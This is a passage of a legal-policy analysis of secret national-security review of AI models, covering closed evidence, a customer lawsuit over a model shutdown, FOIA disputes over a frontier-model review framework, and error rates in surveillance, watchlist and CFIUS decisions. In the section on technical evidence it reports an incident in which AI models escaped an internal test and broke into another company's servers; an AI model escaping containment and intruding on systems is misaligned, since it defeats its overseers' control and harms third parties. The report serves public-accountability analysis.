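Intelligence agencies object that every additional reader makes a leak more likely. *Al Haramain* is awkward for both sides. In 2004 the Treasury accidentally gave the charity's lawyers a top-secret document along with ordinary papers. The lawyers sent copies to the charity's directors, and a newspaper reporter also saw it before the FBI came to collect it. Those lawyers weren't working under the rules for cleared counsel, who read documents in a secure room and face prosecution if they disclose them. Even cleared counsel add some risk, so a judge should be able to keep the most sensitive pages from everyone else.

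The harder objection is that even a summary can expose a source. If only three people knew about the engineer's password, a foreign hacking group could work out which of them talked. Officials can remove names and dates, but in some cases any meaningful summary would identify the informant. They would have to choose between exposing the informant and abandoning the allegation, as the Home Secretary did with AF.

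Choosing between disclosing a meaningful summary of the secret evidence and dropping the allegation is easier for officials when the case concerns an AI exemption than when it concerns a terrorism suspect. If they can't use the allegation, they could still require the hosting company to change all its passwords and let an outside auditor watch its network. These conditions wouldn't remove the risk if the whole company were a front for foreign intelligence. In such a case, a statute could let a judge uphold the refusal of an exemption without giving the applicant a meaningful summary, but only after the judge had read the evidence, heard from a special advocate and found that no condition would be adequate.

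Withholding evidence from the developer is also harder to justify when the evidence is a jailbreak. The developer is the one company that needs the full details, because it has to repair the flaw, and the danger remains until it does. Officials may still want to keep the jailbreak from rivals and customers.

Agencies can also overstate the need for secrecy. The British Supreme Court held its first closed hearing in 2013, in a case about sanctions on an Iranian bank, Bank Mellat. The government had insisted that the judges read a secret judgment, but the judges concluded afterward that reading it had been pointless. The Pentagon submitted a record on Anthropic that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called "slim", and later filed the full record publicly.

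### What changed for people on the no-fly list

Cases about the US no-fly list show what an appeal can achieve for people facing secret evidence. Until 2015, a traveler who couldn't board a plane could complain to the Department of Homeland Security, but its reply neither confirmed nor denied that the traveler was on the list. One such traveler, Ibraheim Mashal, a former Marine who trained dogs for a living, lost work because he couldn't fly to his clients.

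Mashal and 12 other US citizens and permanent residents challenged the system in *Latif v. Holder*. In 2014 a federal judge in Oregon ruled that it violated due process and the Administrative Procedure Act, because the plaintiffs had a right to travel abroad by air, little evidence was needed to put someone on the list, and they had no meaningful chance to correct a mistake. That October, more than four years after the lawsuit began, the government told seven of the 13, including Mashal, that they weren't on the list.

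Under procedures the US government announced in 2015, a US citizen or permanent resident who is refused boarding and complains now gets a letter saying whether they are on the No Fly List. As Donohue describes, they can then ask for a second letter giving the criterion they met and a summary of the evidence, as far as security allows. They can reply with documents before the Transportation Security Administration makes a final decision.

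The change was smaller for people still on the No Fly List. Four of them argued in *Kashem v. Barr* (2019) that they should get fuller reasons, the underlying evidence and a live hearing. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them, holding that the government could withhold some reasons and evidence to protect national security. Appeals courts have also rejected challenges by people on a less restrictive list, who can fly after extra screening.

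The *Latif* lawsuit helped most by forcing officials to confirm people's status and reconsider their cases. People like Mashal gained most before the new procedures existed. An AI regulator could provide some of that benefit without a lawsuit by having a different official review every refusal based on secret evidence.

### Legion LegalTech and the right to sue

The only known lawsuit against the June 12 directive came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It sued the government on June 23. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion's platform depended on Anthropic's models and its developers included Canadians working from Canada. Legion described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to cancel the directive.

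MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the directive exceeded the government's powers under three statutes. One was the APA, but the export-control exemption would probably have blocked that claim. The Harvard Law Review essay notes another argument, that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which the government can't restrict under its emergency sanctions powers. But Lutnick had relied on the export-control statute, which has no such limit.

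Legion would first have needed standing, meaning an injury that the government caused and a court could remedy. The government could have argued that Anthropic, not Lutnick, chose to turn the models off for Americans. The Supreme Court has rejected similar arguments when a third party reacts predictably to a government decision. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), it let fuel producers challenge rules that made carmakers sell more electric cars. Anthropic's shutdown was just as predictable because the company couldn't tell which users were foreign. The directive also covered Legion's Canadian developers in any case.

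Standing wouldn't have given Legion a right to a hearing. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), officials had stopped Medicare and Medicaid payments to a Pennsylvania nursing home. The Supreme Court held that the residents had no due process right to be heard, because the government had acted against the home and harmed the residents only indirectly. Lawmakers who want AI customers to be heard would have to grant them that right. One spokesperson for a group of customers might be enough, since hearing every subscriber would take too long.

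A company usually has standing to sue when an agency lifts a restriction on its competitor, because it will lose business. Under an ordinary statute, a developer could therefore challenge an exemption that officials wrongly gave a rival. It would also have to show that its complaint fits the statute's purpose, and a security statute may not be meant to protect a developer's market share. Export-control law bars challenges under the Administrative Procedure Act.

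Members of the public have even less chance of challenging a wrongful approval. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and journalists who feared future surveillance could not sue because their injury was too speculative. A patient who fears that an approved user will hack a hospital would face the same problem. An AI statute could let an inspector general or a dissenting agency appeal approvals, as agencies can in the export-license system.

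### Keeping a case alive after the restriction ends

Lutnick withdrew the license requirement a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case once access returned, so it never got a ruling. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). That question remains open for the next company that receives a letter imposing such a requirement.

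Federal courts can't decide a moot case, meaning one in which they can no longer give the plaintiff any effective help. But the government can't always make a case moot by reversing the challenged decision. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), officials had taken Yonas Fikre off the no-fly list and promised not to put him back "based on the currently available information". The Supreme Court unanimously let his lawsuit continue because officials might list him again for the same reasons. Similarly, the D.C. Circuit let DJI challenge its 2025 listing even after the Pentagon published a new list in 2026 with new reasons.

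Legion could have made a good argument of this kind, since Lutnick had kept the power to reimpose the controls. Courts also hear some disputes that always end too quickly for a ruling, if the same plaintiff is likely to face the problem again, and eighteen days is too short for a ruling. But a small company whose software is working again has little reason to keep paying lawyers to establish a principle. Donohue cites the Chinese company Gowin Semiconductor and a man on the no-fly list, who also dropped their lawsuits after officials removed them from a list.

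Faster courts would help only a little. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's designation but promised to move quickly and set arguments for May 19, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). It ruled on September 25, 170 days after that refusal. A judge can suspend a restriction within days, but such a ruling is provisional and often addresses the law only briefly.

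If companies could claim damages, fewer cases would end when officials withdraw a restriction. In *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), a Georgia college stopped a student from sharing his religious views on campus, then dropped its policy after he sued. The Supreme Court let the case continue because he had asked for nominal damages, which can be as little as a dollar. The APA doesn't allow damages against the federal government, so Congress would have to authorize them. An AI statute could let a company claim a fixed sum, perhaps $1,000, for an unlawful restriction, even if officials had withdrawn it. Full compensation would deter careless restrictions more, but it might also make officials too slow to act against a dangerous model.

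Lawyers' fees matter at least as much to a company like Legion. Since *Buckhannon v. West Virginia* (2001), a plaintiff generally can't recover its fees if the government gives in before a court rules. In 2007 Congress made an exception for public records lawsuits, and it could do the same for lawsuits over AI restrictions. The plaintiff should have to show that its lawsuit contributed to the withdrawal of the restriction. Legion might have struggled to show this, since Anthropic had been negotiating for more than a week before Legion sued.

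The most reliable solution would work without anyone having to sue. A proposal in War on the Rocks would make the government prove its case and let restrictions lapse if the government misses its deadlines. Congress could add an independent tribunal that reviews every emergency restriction within a few weeks and rules on its legality even if officials have withdrawn it. A tribunal inside the executive branch can rule on withdrawn restrictions because the constitutional rule against deciding moot cases binds only the courts. Officials might be less willing to compromise if withdrawing a restriction didn't spare them an embarrassing ruling. To reduce this risk, the tribunal could limit its review of a withdrawn restriction to legal questions likely to come up again, such as whether using a model remotely counts as an export.

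## What can be published about a secret decision

Even with a good appeals process, the public won't learn what was decided unless someone publishes the results. A security case contains several kinds of information, and the reasons for withholding some of them are much stronger than for others, but officials often treat the whole case as a single secret.

### Seven kinds of information

| Information | Best argument for secrecy | Program that publishes it anyway |
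|---|---|---|
| That a process exists | Confirming it may reveal what officials know | The no-fly list |
| The test | Applicants can design around it | BIS's limits on chip performance |
| Number and length of cases | When there are few developers, a count can identify one | CFIUS's annual report |
| Outcomes | News of a refusal can ruin an innocent company | The federal surveillance court's yearly count of applications granted, changed and denied |
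| Recipients | Hackers learn whose access is worth stealing | The FCC's list of approved router makers |
| Reasons | They can expose a source or a flaw | The surveillance court's edited opinions |
| Technical evidence | Attackers can copy it | CISA's catalog of software flaws that hackers are using |

American agencies sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that they have any records on a subject. Lawyers call this a "Glomar" response, after a ship the CIA used to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. In its *Application to Extend Time to File a Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2025), the Project for Privacy and Surveillance Accountability complains that five agencies gave it this answer without searching their files, and that the D.C. Circuit let them. A Glomar response can make sense for a covert operation, but not for the framework for reviewing frontier models, because a published executive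 order called for that framework.

Surveillance law partly solves the problem of small numbers by letting technology companies publish how many secret demands for data they receive, but only in bands such as 0 to 499. Bands would work for users of a restricted AI model, since more than 100 institutions were on the June list. They would do little to hide a restriction on a developer, because there are only a few developers, but such a restriction is hard to hide anyway when it takes a popular product offline.

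The names of recipients are harder to publish. The FCC can safely name Netgear because a router approval doesn't give Netgear a weapon. But a published list of hospitals with access to Mythos 5 would help a thief choose a target. Officials could instead publish the number of recipients in each industry and name those that agree to be named.

The case for hiding technical evidence weakens once someone has fixed the flaw. *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI models escaped an internal test and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face and independent evaluators published detailed accounts within weeks. El-Mallawany, a lawyer at the nonprofit Protect Democracy, also cites an essay by CAISI's founding director, Jake Taylor, who argued that trusted, independent testing standards are worth the risk of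 disclosure. This is a good argument for publishing test results, but not for publishing the hacking tests themselves, which have to stay secret to work.

### Waivers for federal agencies' own AI

The federal government already publishes reasons for some AI exemptions. Under memorandum M-25-21, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), agencies must take precautions with high-impact AI, such as testing it beforehand and offering human review of decisions. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a precaution that would do more harm than good or seriously impede critical work. For example, a disaster agency might skip some testing of a program that finds damaged houses in aerial photographs, because people could die during the delay.

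The memorandum from the Executive Office of the President requires a written waiver decision based on a risk assessment of the specific system in its setting. The chief AI officer can't delegate the decision to a subordinate, must certify each year that the waiver is still valid, and must reassess it if conditions change significantly. The National Archives is stricter and allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

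The officer must report a waiver to OMB within 30 days, with its scope, justification and evidence. The public gets less detail: OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) told agencies to post a summary of each waiver and its justification on their websites by April 3, 2026. If an agency keeps a system off its public list, it must still publish how many systems have waivers and how many requirements it waived for each. Agencies may not keep a system off the list to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment.

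The total number of waivers is hard to find because each agency posts its own summaries, and the guidance doesn't require OMB to add them up. FedScoop found that a few departments were still working on the safeguards after the April deadline, so an early count could miss waivers they granted later. OMB already receives a form for every waiver, so it could publish a total with little extra work.

A low total would not prove that agencies follow the safeguards. According to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), 56 agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) counts 445 of them as high-impact. In another 110 cases, OMB's rules presumed that a system was high-impact but the agency decided it wasn't, or about one for every four that stayed in the category. Many of those decisions may be correct, since the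 presumption covers broad categories, but the public can't easily check. M-25-21 appears to require a published summary of each decision, yet OMB's later instructions cover only summaries of waivers. The public inventory lists the agency's decision but has no field for its reasons.

Small, short pilot programs don't need a waiver to be exempt from the safeguards. The chief AI officer must certify each pilot and keep a central record, but the memorandum doesn't require the agency to publish that record.

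### Waivers in national security systems

M-25-21 doesn't apply to AI in national security systems. Under the Biden administration, the Executive Office of the President set separate terms for AI in those systems in its *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024).

| | M-25-21 (2025) | National security framework (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | More risk to safety or rights, or an unacceptable impediment to critical operations | Similar, plus "exceptionally grave damage to national security" |
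| Duration | No fixed end; yearly certification | One year, renewable |
| Report inside government | To OMB within 30 days | To the department head and the President's national security adviser within three days |
| Published | Summary and justification of each waiver | Yearly count of all waivers and of active ones |

The 2024 framework had tighter internal controls than M-25-21 but gave the public less information. Its terms may not have remained in force after President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 in June 2026. They are still a useful precedent, because their drafters thought that even intelligence agencies could safely publish a count. The Commerce Department could probably do the same for AI exemptions given to banks and hospitals.

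### What the law keeps confidential

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask a federal agency for its records. The agency must release them unless they fall under one of nine exemptions, a word that here means a ground for withholding records. Four of these matter most in security cases:

- Exemption 1 covers properly classified information.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. It often overlaps with Exemption 1. In the Justice Department's *Project for Privacy and Surveillance Accountability v. ODNI* (2025), a summary of a court ruling, both claims depended on whether disclosure would reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods.
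- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential business information that the government got from someone else. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court applied it to stores' food-stamp sales, which the stores kept private and the government had promised not to disclose.
- Exemption 5 covers privileged internal documents, including legal advice and debate before a decision. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the protection for debate doesn't extend to the policy an agency finally adopts.

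An agency that withholds part of a record must release the rest if it can reasonably separate the two.

CFIUS and BIS each have confidentiality statutes that qualify under FOIA Exemption 3. CFIUS may not publish anything the parties file, although it can share the material with Congress and with allied governments for security purposes. The best argument for this rule is that companies would be less candid about their weaknesses if rivals could read their filings. The parties can disclose their own information, and CFIUS can publish totals.

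The Export Control Reform Act keeps even more from the public. BIS must withhold license applications and the licenses themselves unless the Commerce Secretary decides that release is in the national interest. BIS does publish the names of companies it puts on the Entity List, usually with a sentence or two of reasons, so the public can learn which foreign companies BIS distrusts but not which exporters it has licensed to supply them. If the confidentiality rule covers the June list of approved Mythos 5 users, Lutnick could still publish the list by deciding that its release is in the national interest.

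### The lawsuit over the frontier-model framework

Protect Democracy has tested these rules on the framework that the White House finished in August. On August 7, the group asked four agencies for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis. It also asked about Gold Eagle, the government clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds. The agencies had 10 days to decide whether to speed up the request. El-Mallawany recounts that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it had too few staff to answer within 20 days. The White House science office wouldn't accept the request as an email attachment. BIS and the Treasury hadn't acknowledged it by September 1, when Protect Democracy sued.

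Within two weeks of the lawsuit, the science office released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had blacked out nearly everything except the names of two people involved. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories of records. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement between the two sides.

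The refusal came in an October 30 letter from the cyber director's office, on behalf of all four agencies. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives an account of the letter and its index, which Protect Democracy posted online. The government found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld all of them:

| Records | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
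|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order of May 24, cited as the record on legal authority | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners officials had cleared, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index by itself shows that the framework is only seven pages long and that officials were still sending companies cleared names in mid-September. The government also cited only a draft of the June 2 order for the legal authority behind the framework and Gold Eagle. It may have a fuller legal opinion that the search didn't cover, but a draft order would be a weak basis for deciding who may use a product.

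The government's best argument is for withholding the partners' names. It says they come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted for national security purposes, which is the kind of information Exemption 4 protects. But the decision about which names to clear came from officials, not from a customer. Officials could probably release the dates and the number of partners for each model.

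The case for withholding the framework's text looks weaker. An official reportedly acknowledged in August that the framework wasn't classified. Officials can classify a record after someone requests it, but only document by document, under the direction of the agency's head or another designated senior official. For Exemption 3, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, whose secrecy clause covers warning signs of cyberattacks and defenses against them. A description of how officials review models doesn't obviously fall under that clause, although parts of it might.

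Exemption 5's privilege for internal deliberations shouldn't cover a finished policy. The privilege for presidential communications is a better argument for withholding one because it can protect final documents. In *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), however, a federal judge ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that had circulated widely within the government. The AI framework seems to have been shared even more widely, since White House officials planned to discuss it with companies in August. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of that preview and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the text published.

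Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims by November 6. If Protect Democracy wins, a judge can order the government to release the records, but can't use the case to decide whether officials cleared the right partners. Requesters who don't sue could wait a long time. The Office of the National Cyber Director (2026) had 239 overdue requests in the second quarter of fiscal 2026 and processed 65. At that rate, it would need about 11 months to clear them even if no new ones arrived. The government-wide backlog reached a record in fiscal 2025, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*.

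### What Congress and auditors can see

Some officials outside the process can read what the public can't.

| Overseer | What it can correct | What it can't correct |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional committee | A bad statute, a missing budget, or a policy that officials can't defend at a hearing | A single decision, except by passing a law |
| Inspector general | Misconduct and broken internal rules, by exposing them | A decision that was lawful but unwise |
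| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Patterns across many cases, through public recommendations | An urgent case, or an agency that ignores it |

Congress once had more power over individual exemptions. Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya, had overstayed his visa, and an immigration judge let him stay in the United States because deporting him would cause extreme hardship. The House of Representatives reversed that decision by its own vote. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that such a reversal also had to pass the Senate and go to the President, who could veto it. A committee that thinks an AI exemption is dangerous can therefore question the official responsible but can't cancel the exemption.

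BIS must give export-license records to the chair or senior minority-party member of a congressional committee with jurisdiction if either requests them. The committee can't publish confidential records unless it decides that keeping them secret is contrary to the national interest. This right of access should cover the licensing records behind the June 12 letter to Anthropic, but it probably doesn't cover the voluntary framework, which the White House set up outside the export-control statute. Congressional leaders and senior members of certain committees can request a briefing on a CFIUS case once it is over.

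Individual members of Congress have much less power than committees to get answers. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators wrote to administration officials in October about the industry's influence on the framework. Such a letter can draw attention to the issue, but a senator can't force an answer alone. Committees can issue subpoenas, but they usually need votes from the majority party, which in 2026 was also the President's party.

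Members of Congress who see secret material may be unable to tell voters what is wrong. In 2021, Senators Ron Wyden and Martin Heinrich wrote a letter to the heads of the intelligence community and the CIA. When a nonprofit later requested the letter, the government withheld parts of it, according to the Justice Department's summary.

An inspector general is an auditor inside a department who can read nearly all its files. The Commerce Department's inspector general could check whether staff applied the same test to two similar hospitals, and could refer a bribe to prosecutors. But the White House offices that hold the framework have no inspector general. Legal protections also may not keep an inspector general in office. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025, and a federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors.

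GAO works for Congress, so the President can't fire its staff. The export-control statute gives it access to licensing records. It can sue an agency for other records, although the President or OMB's director can block the suit in some cases. GAO is well placed to find problems that don't show up in any single case, such as one office taking twice as long as another. But its audits often take a year or more, and agencies don't have to follow its advice. When GAO made two recommendations to OMB about guidance on federal AI, OMB agreed with one and disputed the other.

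## Error rates and outcomes in secret national-security review

Auditors and academics have studied surveillance orders, terrorist watchlist entries and CFIUS reviews closely enough to give some idea of how often officials get them wrong. The targets of surveillance and watchlisting take no part in the original decision. Companies take part in CFIUS reviews but may never see the most important evidence.

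### The surveillance court's approval rate

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the government may wiretap or search people it suspects of acting for a foreign power, which can include a terrorist group. Only the government appears before the judge, and most targets never find out they were targeted. From 1979 to 2012, the judges denied 11 of the 33,900 requests that federal agencies made (Clarke 2014, *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*). Many people in Congress, the press and universities concluded that the court was a rubber stamp.

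Clarke argues that the approval rate is no evidence either way, because government lawyers choose which requests to make. Each application takes lawyers' and intelligence officers' time, and losing repeatedly before the same small group of judges is embarrassing. After thousands of requests, the lawyers can also predict what the judges will accept. The court's staff usually tell them the judge's preliminary view before they file the final version, so if they have guessed wrong, they can repair the request or drop it. Neither choice counts as a denial.

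Two figures for 2013 support this account. The government made 1,588 requests for electronic surveillance that year, and the judges denied none and modified 34, or about 2%, according to the legal site Lawfare. But the court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, reported that over three months that year, 24.4% of matters involved substantive changes after the court raised questions or took other action. The judges apparently had most of their influence before the official count began. Walton gave few details, though, and the 24.4% would also include any requests that judges trimmed but should have refused.

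Clarke also points out that judges approved 99.93% of some 50,000 requests for ordinary criminal wiretaps between 1968 and 2012. This comparison is less persuasive, since those judges may be too lenient as well. Police also have a reason to be careful that is mostly missing from intelligence cases, because a defense lawyer may later challenge the wiretap in court.

A hypothetical example shows how little one can learn from an approval rate. Suppose an agency wants to make 1,000 requests, of which 800 are sound and 200 are weak. Its reviewer could be strict but predictable, careless, or so slow and unpleasant that the agency submits only its most important requests.

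| | Strict reviewer | Careless reviewer | Unpleasant reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound requests made | 800 | 800 | 500 |
| Weak requests made | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Approval rate | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Weak requests in the approved files | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Sound requests never made | 0 | 0 | 300 |

Nobody could tell these reviewers apart by their approval rates. An auditor who read the approved files could catch the careless reviewer but would find no fault with the unpleasant one, because the 300 missing requests left no files. Approval rates are still useful for spotting sudden changes, or gaps between similar groups of applicants, that someone can investigate.

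### What auditors found in 29 surveillance files

In December 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general reported significant errors or omissions in all four successful applications to surveil Carter Page, an American who had advised Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The FBI had overstated the reliability of an informant, Christopher Steele, and kept using his information after his main source had contradicted parts of it. The department later conceded that the last two applications had lacked probable cause, the legal standard for approval.

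The inspector general then checked whether that case was typical. FBI agents must keep a "Woods file" with a document to support every factual claim in an application. Auditors visited eight field offices and picked 29 of more than 700 applications concerning Americans or permanent residents. *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (Horowitz, 2020) reported that the FBI couldn't find the original Woods file for four of them. The other 25 applications all had apparent errors or poorly supported claims, about 20 each on average.

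FBI and Justice Department lawyers next compared the applications with the bureau's other records. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) reports that the department told the court about 209 errors in 27 of the 29 applications. Many were trivial, including 38 typing errors and 42 wrong dates. The department considered four errors material and concluded that none had undermined the case for surveillance. In one of the four, the FBI told the judge that a target had expressed support for an organization but left out evidence that the target had done so to provoke law enforcement.

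These findings are strong evidence of careless work behind a nearly perfect approval rate, but much weaker evidence about how many approvals were wrong. The department judged how serious its own errors were, and the inspector general's staff did not assess which ones mattered or look for facts the FBI had left out. Omissions may be the most dangerous errors in a one-sided process, because the judge has no way to notice them. In May 2020, the department began separate reviews to look for omissions.

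Material errors appeared in three of the 29 applications, or about 10%, but the auditors chose the applications by judgment rather than at random, so that rate may not hold for applications in general. Even in a random sample of 29, three errors would be consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 27%.

The FBI already had good warning of the problem. Its own lawyers and the Justice Department's had reviewed 42 applications from the same offices and found about 390 problems in 39 of them. Horowitz explains that field offices knew in advance which applications the reviewers would read and had time to collect missing documents. FBI headquarters checked that its field lawyers had done their reviews, but didn't use the results to look for patterns. An AI exemption office could make the same mistake if it audited its files every year but nobody compared the audits.

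### Whether an opponent would help

Clarke predicted in 2014 that having someone occasionally argue against the government in important cases would barely change the court's approval rate. The next year, Congress created a panel of security-cleared outside lawyers whom judges can call on in some cases. If Clarke is right about how government lawyers choose their requests, a steady approval rate would be poor evidence that the outside lawyers make no difference. They might still persuade a judge to narrow an order, or get the FBI to correct an error before the judge relies on it.

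A fair test would assign an outside lawyer to a random half of similar cases and have auditors count the errors in both halves without knowing which cases had a lawyer. Comparing cases in which judges chose to appoint a lawyer with the rest would be misleading, because judges would tend to ask for help with the hardest ones.

Anthropic's answer to the Pentagon's claim about live interference with Claude shows that an opposing party can correct officials' factual errors. But people usually sue when they think officials have made a serious mistake, so estimates based on lawsuits would overstate how often an opposing party would change an ordinary decision.

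### Watchlist errors in both directions

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's earlier report *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices* (2009) measured wrongful omissions from the watchlist as well as wrongful entries. Auditors compared the files of 216 terrorism investigations in Los Angeles, Miami and Minneapolis with the watchlist to see whether agents had added and removed people as FBI policy required.

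Agents failed to nominate someone who belonged on the list in 32 of the investigations (15%). In the closed cases reviewed, they failed to remove someone who should have come off the list in 8% and missed the deadline for removal in 72%. Several people whose names matched those of omitted suspects tried to cross the US border before the FBI had listed those suspects. One former suspect stayed on the list for nearly five years after the FBI closed the case.

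The auditors also examined all 68,669 identities the FBI had contributed to the list and found that 35% belonged to cases without a current terrorism designation. The 35% figure isn't an error rate, because the FBI may keep some people on the list after closing a case, and one person can have several identities. But many of the records in a sample the auditors checked were for people the FBI should have removed.

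The study's main weakness is that the auditors tested whether agents had followed policy, not whether the people were dangerous. An agent could follow policy and still list a harmless person who was under investigation. The three field offices audited may also not represent the whole bureau.

Routine errors of this kind seem fixable. Courthouse News reports that a later audit found no terrorism suspects whom the FBI had failed to nominate, but it did find other problems, including inconsistent instructions to agents.

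A list of trusted partners for a restricted AI model could go wrong in the same ways as the watchlist. In 2009, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found some of the weakest controls over names added to the watchlist by unusual routes. At least 73 people had been added from intelligence reports, and the FBI had no process for updating or removing their entries. Similarly, a company that officials add to an AI list after a phone call from a cabinet secretary might stay there after a change of owner because no employee is responsible for removing it.

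### What researchers can learn about CFIUS from outside

CFIUS publishes counts of its cases but not the evidence in them, so researchers have looked for its effects in share prices, takeovers and patents. Connell and Huang (2014), in *An Empirical Analysis of CFIUS*, asked whether blocked deals benefited American companies and whether CFIUS treated buyers from some countries unfairly.

For the first question, they studied five deals that failed amid security objections between 1990 and 2012, including Ralls's wind farms. They compared the share prices of American companies in the buyer's industry with the wider market on the day each deal was blocked or opposition to it peaked. The companies gained about 2.1% more than expected, probably because they faced less competition for the target and similar companies. Chevron, for example, bought the oil company Unocal in 2005 for $1.5 billion less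 than a Chinese company had bid.

The 2.1% gain is a rough estimate because it covers 82 companies on only five days, and companies in one industry tend to rise and fall together. Twenty-nine of them were energy companies used as a comparison for Ralls, although the objection to its wind farms concerned a Navy site. When Connell and Huang dropped Ralls and another poorly matched deal, the gain rose to about 4.5%, but they warn that changing a sample after seeing the results makes false findings more likely.

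Researchers used company filings, law firms' announcements and a commercial database to find 76 deals that had gone through national-security reviews. They tested whether the buyer's nationality predicted which deals would collapse, after allowing for the target's industry and other factors. They found no sign of bias against any country. The best predictor of collapse was how often the buyer's country came up in American court cases under the Espionage Act.

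This is only partly reassuring. Missing data left 30 deals in the fullest analysis, too few to detect anything but very large bias. Every buyer from a given country received the same espionage score, so prejudice against Chinese companies could look like caution about Chinese spying. Connell and Huang had to assume that CFIUS caused every collapse, and they couldn't test whether it picks buyers of some nationalities for review more often. Chen, Li and Wang, in *Are Chinese Acquirers Discriminated against in Cross-border Mergers and Acquisitions?*, likewise had to find their cases through news reports and announcements, which leave out deals that nobody made public.

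Takeover records provide a much larger sample. After Congress strengthened CFIUS in 2007, the share of its reviews that led to a full investigation rose from about 2% to 45%. Among American public companies from 1990 to 2016, the yearly chance of a foreign takeover fell after the change by about half a percentage point in security-related industries, relative to other industries. That is a large drop, since the average chance of a takeover was only 2.1%. American buyers didn't pull back from the same industries, so a general slump there is unlikely to be the cause. But the detailed rules arrived in November 2008, during the financial crisis, which may have affected foreign buyers differently from American ones.

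One blocked deal can discourage others. *National Security Policies and Corporate Investment* treats each CFIUS denial as news that changes companies' estimates of the chance of a future block. *Shielding or Stifling* (2025) studies young companies in the same sector as a blocked deal, which often hope to be bought by a larger company. Using deals blocked from 2008 through 2017, it compares sectors before and after their first block and finds 18% fewer patented inventions afterward, an effect that lasts about three years. Patents are an imperfect measure because companies can keep inventions secret. A sector that attracts a CFIUS block may also come under export controls or other political pressure at about the same time.

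The effects differ by nationality. *Selective Scrutiny* finds, in data from 2013 to 2023, that Chinese companies sharply reduced their purchases of American technology companies after Congress expanded CFIUS's powers again in 2018. It interprets this as a selective effect of the law. Some of the drop probably had other causes, since China had begun restricting its companies' foreign purchases before 2018 and a trade war started that year.

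A fall in Chinese purchases could mean that the law worked as intended, that it scared off harmless buyers, or both. *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?* reviews research on both sides of that question and concludes that foreign investment in startups measurably transfers knowledge abroad, which may justify some concern, but that restrictions also reduce startups' funding and disrupt American investors' networks. To find out how often CFIUS was right, researchers would need the classified evidence and some way of knowing what the blocked buyers would have done.

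### Applicants who are missing from the data

Security officials who review exemption requests are more likely to discover a wrongful approval than a wrongful refusal. If they approve a hospital and one of its employees uses a restricted model to attack another network, investigators may trace the attack back to the approval. If they refuse a safe hospital, nothing happens that would reveal the mistake. Banks have the same problem, because they see which borrowers default but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. Officials who learn only from the errors they discover will therefore tend to become stricter, even if most of their refusals are already mistaken, which can easily happen when dangerous applicants are rare.

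Other applicants withdraw before a formal refusal, after an official hints that the answer will be no, as government lawyers do in the surveillance court and companies do at CFIUS. Some never apply because they expect a long wait or a large legal bill. Connell and Huang suspected that deterred bidders were the largest economic cost of CFIUS, but could not measure it.

The missing applicants probably differ from the ones researchers can see. Public companies often have to tell investors about a CFIUS review that could affect their business, while a small private company can give up on a foreign investor without telling anyone. An AI exemption office that surveyed only its applicants would likewise hear mostly from organizations large enough to apply.

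### Records that would make an AI office's errors measurable

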